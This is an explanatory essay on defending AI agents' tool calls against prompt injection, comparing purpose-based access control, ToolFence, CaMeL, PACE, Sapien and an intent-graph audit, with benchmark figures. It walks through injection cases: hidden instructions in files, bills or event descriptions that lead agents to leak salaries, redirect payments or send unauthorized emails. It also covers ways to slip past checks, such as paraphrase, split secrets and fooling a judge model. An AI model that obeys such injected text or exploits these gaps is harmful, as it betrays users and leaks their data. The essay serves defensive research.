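A trial run shows which calls a new rule would refuse, but an administrator still has to decide which refusals are right. Suppose the log contains the analyst's query `SELECT name, salary FROM payroll`. The entry shows that the query lists everyone's salary, but not whether it came from a user who wanted the list for a pay review or from an injected instruction.

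If the company's analysts never need salaries, database grants can block their access to the salary table. But if they prepare the figures for a pay review each spring, their account must be able to read the table, and the grants can't distinguish that use from misuse. The reporter's email raises the same difficulty because its body is unrestricted. An email containing salaries could be a summary that a manager requested or a leak.

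Better patterns and parsers can't resolve these cases. Supporters of fixed rules accept that and try to limit the damage a wrong call can do. Other designers give the check more information, such as the user's request, the source of each value or the agent's earlier calls.

### Two identical calls

Consider two runs by the same analyst agent.

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | List salaries for the pay review | Total sales by region |
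| What prompted the query | The request | An instruction hidden in a report file |
| Call to `run_query` | `SELECT name, salary FROM payroll` | `SELECT name, salary FROM payroll` |
| Right decision | Permit | Refuse |

Let f be any rule that takes the call's text and returns a decision. The calls c₁ and c₂ are the same, so

c₁ = c₂ implies f(c₁) = f(c₂)

and f is wrong on one of the two days. This is true whether f is a regular expression, a complete SQL parser or a language model that reads only the call. Adding the agent's role doesn't help, because the role is also the same. The rule needs another input x that differs between the two days, so that f(c₁, x₁) can differ from f(c₂, x₂).

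In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to reviewing a tool before installation. In their example, two versions of a mail tool share the same code, which sends whatever body the model writes. One version's instructions tell the model to fill in a fixed template, while the other's tell it to copy a credential into the message. A reviewer who examines only the code and the interface cannot tell the versions apart and must treat them alike. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that the check belongs immediately before each call, when the actual values and the user's request are both available.

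The missing information can be of three kinds:

- **Purpose** is the reason for the call, such as a pay review.
- **Origin** is where a value came from, such as the user's request or a stranger's web page.
- **Sequence** is what the agent did before. Calls that are harmless singly can leak salaries together, as with the analyst and the reporter.

One kind of information about a call doesn't provide the others. For example, if the user asked the agent to email Jo Lee, a check on where her address came from would pass even if a hijacked agent sent her the salaries.

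### Purpose-based access control

Database researchers worked on controlling access by purpose long before language-model agents existed. Privacy policies typically promise that a company will use customers' data only for certain purposes, but ordinary access control considers only who may do what to which data. *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (Byun and Li, 2008) adds purposes to the decision. Each piece of data has intended purposes, and each query has an access purpose, which the user states in an extra clause, as in `SELECT name FROM customer FOR marketing`.

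Purposes form a tree, with general ones above specific ones. If A is the set of allowed purposes for some data and B the set of prohibited ones, the data is available for the purposes in

A↓ \ B↕

where A↓ is A with everything below it in the tree, and B↕ is B with everything above and below it. In Byun and Li's example tree, General-Purpose is above Admin, which is above Profiling and Analysis. If a company allows Admin but prohibits Profiling, then A↓ contains Admin, Profiling and Analysis, while B↕ contains Profiling, Admin and General-Purpose. Only Analysis remains. A user can't get around the ban on profiling by stating the broader purpose Admin.

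The harder problem is learning the access purpose, and Byun and Li consider three ways to do it. The system can ask users to state their purpose, but then privacy depends entirely on their honesty. It can assign a purpose to each application in advance, but this doesn't work for complex applications that use data for several purposes. Or it can infer the purpose from context. If someone in the shipping department opens a customer's address in a particular application during business hours, the purpose is probably shipping. But it is hard to make such inferences both accurately and efficiently.

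Byun and Li have users state a purpose and check it against the user's role. In one of their examples, only online marketing team members who send service updates may state that purpose, and only between 9 am and 5 pm. The check shows that a user is entitled to the purpose, but not that the query serves it. An analyst agent could add `FOR pay_review` to its query on both Monday and Tuesday, and the role check would accept both queries.

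The other two methods also have equivalents for agents. The narrow `sales_total` tool has a built-in purpose, while `run_query` could be used for almost any purpose. Inferring purpose from context is more promising for agents than it was for databases, because the user has usually described the task in writing.

### ToolFence and the origin of a value

ToolFence's permissions, which a model writes from the user's request, also record where a parameter's value must come from. Each permission covers one tool, limits how often the agent may use it and gives every parameter one of three bindings:

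| Binding | Values accepted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attested | The exact value in the user's request or a trusted record | A recipient the user named |
| Derived | A value that a specified tool returned during this session | An account number in a bill the user pointed to |
| Free | Any value | A parameter that carries no authority |

The main example in *ToolFence* is a tool called `send_money` with two parameters, `recipient` and `amount`. A user asks the agent to pay $100 to BillPay, which produces this permission:

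```text
tool:       send_money (financial)
recipient:  attested from the request = BillPay
amount:     attested from the request = 100
uses:       1
```

Suppose an attacker injects an instruction to send the $100 to Mallory instead. A tool allowlist would permit this call because it uses the correct tool. ToolFence blocks it because the recipient doesn't match the attested value. ToolFence may have recorded Mallory's name from a tool's output, but tool output can't create a permission. If the agent pays BillPay and then tries to pay again, ToolFence blocks the second payment because the permission allows only one use.

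Derived bindings help with requests such as "pay this bill", where the user doesn't give the account number. ToolFence accepts a number only if it appeared in the output of the specified tool, and refuses the call if that tool hasn't run. An attacker who can add text to the bill could still supply an account number that satisfies the binding.

If no permission covers a call, a separate model decides whether the task needs the call and can grant a new permission. Ordinary code then checks the call again.

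The team tested ToolFence with four models and six styles of injected instruction. With ToolFence, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded against any of the models. For Qwen3-max, attack success fell from 21.2% to zero, and utility without attacks fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. In a separate test on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, the team removed parts of the system one at a time. Attacks succeeded 45.4% of the time without a defence, 5.1% with ToolFence and 24.0% when ToolFence didn't check the bindings. This is good evidence that checking the bindings stopped many of the attacks, and that checking tools and effects alone was not enough.

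ToolFence did worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark in which attackers spread their instructions over many records so that a harmful action looks like a necessary step. With Qwen3-max, attacks still succeeded 29.4% of the time, down from 76.3%.

In a further test, ToolFence permitted five of 285 unauthorized calls. All five came from one task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord". The number came from the user, so its origin was correct. The *ToolFence* paper treats this as a built-in limit of checking origins, which can't show whether someone deceived the user.

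### CaMeL and PACE

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes larger changes to the agent. As *ToolFence* describes it, one model plans the task from the user's request, and a second, isolated model processes untrusted data. An interpreter runs the plan and tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. With suitable tags on the payroll table, the interpreter could block an email containing salaries to anyone outside human resources. A pattern on the email's address can't do this, because it has no record of where the body came from.

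PACE keeps the ordinary agent loop and checks each call just before it runs:

1. It freezes the call's arguments and links them to the earlier results they came from.
2. It lists the effects that the tool's definition declares, such as sending data to a recipient.
3. It looks for a recorded path from protected data or untrusted content to a risky effect. It also checks whether the user's request authorizes each effect.
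4. It blocks, changes or runs the call, then records the outcome for use in later checks.

If a query returns salaries that the company has labelled as protected, PACE can connect them to the body of a later email by looking for the exact values and a fixed set of encoded forms. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss a paraphrase, a translation or a secret split into pieces. It also can't trace an effect that a tool's definition leaves out.

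The PACE paper proves that a strict version of PACE cuts every recorded path to a risky effect, but it tests a looser version. The looser version can let a call run when the path check blocks it but the authorization check accepts it, and the proof then no longer applies.

Their tests of each check alone suggest why they needed this exception. On a set of AgentDojo cases, both checks stopped every attack, but the path check reduced utility from 76.8% to 13.6%, while the authorization check reduced it to 64.6%. Agents read outside content during most tasks, so there is nearly always a path from untrusted content to the next action. Origin is therefore a poor reason to refuse a call unless the rule also specifies which origins the task permits.

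The PACE and ToolFence teams also ran CaMeL on AgentDojo. PACE reports results for the most successful type of attack on each model, while ToolFence reports averages.

| Test | Defence | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence's test, Qwen3-max | None | 21.2% | 66.3% |
| | CaMeL | 0.0% | 43.1% |
| | ToolFence | 0.0% | 64.3% |
| PACE's test, Qwen-3.8-27B | None | 48.0% | 62.6% |
| | CaMeL | 0.3% | 35.1% |
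| | PACE | 0.0% | 59.7% |
| PACE's test, gpt-5.6-luna | None | 100.0% | 73.8% |
| | CaMeL | 36.1% | 57.0% |
| | PACE | 8.1% | 72.1% |

The two teams agree that CaMeL greatly reduces utility but disagree about how well it protects. Both tested a competitor's system, so neither result is neutral. On AgentDyn, where agents must change their plans as they work, Li and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 0% to 3.75% of tasks, depending on the model. CaMeL was also slow in ToolFence's timing test, taking 81.7 seconds per task, compared with 6.3 for the undefended agent and 10.3 for ToolFence.

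PACE lowered utility by at most three percentage points on the full benchmarks, compared with no defence. But on the smaller set of AgentDyn cases that the team used to test PACE's parts, utility fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. In a search for attacks that adapt to the defence, none of 30 succeeded against PACE, while 21 succeeded against the undefended agent. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as about 11%.

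### Sapien's expressions over whole runs

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies regular expressions to the whole sequence of tool calls instead of to single values. In its notation, a dot means "then", `+` means "or", and `||` lets two subtasks mix their steps in any order. `@` saves a call and its result under a name so that a later condition can refer to them.

Suppose one agent has the `sales_total` tool as well as `run_query` and `send_email`, and a user asks it to email Jo Lee the 2025 sales totals by region. A rule for this task could be:

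```text
sales_total(group_by="region", year=2025)@totals
  . send_email(to="jo.lee@example.com",
               body=PREDICATE(known_numbers))
```

The condition on the body is a short Python function:

```python
def known_numbers(body):
    return numbers(body) <= numbers(totals.result)
```

Here `numbers` is a helper that collects the numbers in a text, and `<=` tests whether every number in the email is also in the saved totals. The rule gives these results for six calls in order:

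| Proposed call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email Jo Lee | Refused | The sales totals must come first |
| Query the payroll table | Refused | No step uses `run_query` |
| Get 2025 totals by region | Permitted | It matches the first step |
| Email Jo Lee a salary | Refused | The number isn't in the totals |
| Email Jo Lee the totals | Permitted | It matches the second step |
| Send the same email again | Refused | The rule allows one email |

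If h is the run so far and L is the set of complete runs the rule describes, Sapien permits call c when

there is a continuation w such that h·c·w ∈ L

The run must still be able to end in a permitted way. To check this, Sapien turns the rule into a finite-state machine and keeps the saved results alongside the current state.

The example also shows how such a rule can fail. It rejects the phrase "Sales for 2025" if the tool's result doesn't include the year, and it accepts a salary written in words. Tiffany and colleagues found similar errors in rules that a model had written. One rule required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury", so a legitimate step failed.

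The model writes each rule from the user's request before the agent starts. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, the rule contains a placeholder, which the model fills in after the agent has fetched the list. For conditions that code can't test, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document, the rule can include a yes-or-no question for a language model to answer.

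Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely. They then checked whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal, rather than counting how often the agent obeyed an injection. They treated every question to a language model as if the attacker got the desired answer. Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, depending on the model, and tool allowlists written for each task ruled out 83% to 87%. For Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, the researchers wrote attack goals that used the same tools as the tasks. Sapien ruled out 65% of these 212 attacks, and the allowlists ruled out 32%. This test is harsher than those used for ToolFence and PACE, so the rates aren't comparable.

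Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an unrestricted agent and came within 4% of the unrestricted success rate on Toolathlon. It was much slower on short tasks. The average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 without it. On each benchmark, more than four-fifths of the attacks that remained possible depended on the meaning of text, such as the content of a file or message.

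### Auditing calls against the user's objective

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) describes a more direct test of purpose. Before the agent reads any outside content, a model turns the user's objective into a graph of the steps the objective should require. Each step lists the permitted tools and any conditions on their parameters, and arrows show which steps must come before others.

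For each call, ordinary code checks whether the tool is in the graph, whether the earlier steps are complete and whether the parameters meet the conditions. It also flags a call that repeats values from a recently rejected one. In one example, the user asks who is invited to a networking event, and the graph contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains a hidden instruction to send an email, so the agent calls `send_email`, and the audit blocks the call.

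A reasoning model, which Shavit calls the guardian, then reviews the calls that the code has blocked or flagged. It receives the objective, the graph, the earlier calls and the reason for the flag. It can also run small tests, such as checking whether a recipient's address appears in the objective. It doesn't receive the tools' output, so text hidden in a document reaches it only if the agent copies that text into a call. Without that output, however, the guardian can't verify where a parameter's value came from.

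Shavit replayed recorded AgentDojo runs by a 2024 version of GPT-4o and checked which calls the audit would have stopped. The table covers 76 tasks that Shavit kept out of development. An attack counts as successful if the audit would have allowed the first malicious call that did more than look up the user's own data.

| Checks | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks with a flag or block | Ordinary tasks blocked |
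|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools only | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and parameters | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools, parameters and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and parameters, with lookups exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

If malicious lookups are counted as well, the full audit would have let 3.3% of attacks through. The limits on order added only a little protection and nearly doubled the share of blocked tasks. Exempting lookups of the user's own data roughly halved that share without letting any additional harmful steps through. Web pages were not exempt, because an agent can leak data through the address it requests.

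When lookups were exempt and there were no limits on order, the guardian released 7 of 28 legitimate calls that the audit had stopped and none of 226 harmful ones. In one set of graphs, this reduced the share of ordinary tasks with a flag from 27.6% to 21.1%. The median review took 3.6 seconds.

The results depend on the assumption that an agent doesn't find another route after a refusal. Shavit also tried a newer model in live runs, but none of the 20 attacks succeeded even without a defence, so the audit had nothing to prevent. Nobody has tested the audit against attacks designed to fool the guardian. In AgentDojo's published live runs on the same tasks, the simple tool filter allowed 6.5% of attacks with no loss of utility, so the case for the more elaborate audit rests on a small improvement.

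Shavit also simulated someone taking over a user's account partway through a session. The audit detected this no better than chance, because the impostor's requests produced new graphs and the agent's calls matched them. Using requests to explain calls therefore depends on the requests coming from the user.

### Labels and missing steps

Critics of origin tracking object that somebody has to label data and adapt the agent. CaMeL needs its own interpreter. PACE needs a definition of each tool that declares all its effects, and it blocks calls to tools without one. ToolFence needs a trusted list of tools that marks which parameters carry authority. This is a small amount of work for the imaginary company's few tools, but it would be a lot for an organization with hundreds.

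Tiffany and colleagues add that label-based systems approve any action that untrusted data hasn't influenced. They therefore don't stop an agent that picks the wrong action by itself. Sapien uses no labels and can block such an action if it falls outside the expected sequence, but it has to predict that sequence. Both approaches therefore depend on certain facts that a person or a model must supply in advance.

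Plans written in advance also leave out legitimate steps. In Shavit's recordings, about 15% of ordinary runs used a tool that the graph omitted. ToolFence addresses this problem with additional grants, but these depend on a model's judgement. Without the grants, utility under attack in the ASB test fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, lower than with no defence.

### Models as judges of intent

A model that judges intent can itself be misled. In a July 2026 report, the AI Now Institute showed this for models that decide which actions are safe to approve automatically (described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*).

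The harm from such a mistake depends on what the judge can do. In Sapien, a model that answers a question about an email can only add a reason to refuse. If an attacker fools it, the rules on tools, order and recipients still apply. In ToolFence and Shavit's audit, the judge can permit a call that the rules would otherwise refuse, so an attacker who fools it can get such a call through. ToolFence suggests that this contributed to some of the successful attacks on AgentLAB, where the reviewing model may have approved overly broad permissions. A judge that can only refuse is safer in this respect, but it can't permit a legitimate step that the plan left out.

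Limiting what the judge reads also makes it harder to manipulate, but the judge may then lack the evidence it needs. Shavit's guardian sees no tool results, and Sapien's judge sees only the texts it has to compare. The user's request is enough to decide whether Tuesday's payroll query came from the user or the report file, but the judge may need the bill, and perhaps the supplier's earlier bills, to decide whether an account number on it is genuine.

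### Choices that the task leaves open

Even a check with accurate information about purpose, origin and sequence has to permit some bad decisions. If a user asks an agent to "reply to Bob" and the inbox contains messages from two people called Bob, Sapien permits a reply to either. An attacker who calls himself Bob can exploit this without breaking any rule. Tiffany and colleagues suggest asking the user which Bob they mean.

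Asking the user a question doesn't help when the task requires judgement. One of the Toolathlon tasks was to compile interview feedback into a file, and the attacker's goal was to change a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. The agent has to write that file and decide what to put in it in either case. An agent's final answer to the user may not involve a tool call, in which case none of the checks on tool calls apply to it.

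The company's analyst could do similar harm with permitted calls. A manager asks it which product to discontinue, and it reads the right sales figures from the right table. It then recommends dropping the most profitable product, perhaps because it misread the figures or because it read a note in the reports folder praising a rival product. The query is necessary, its values come from the request, and the calls are in the right order.
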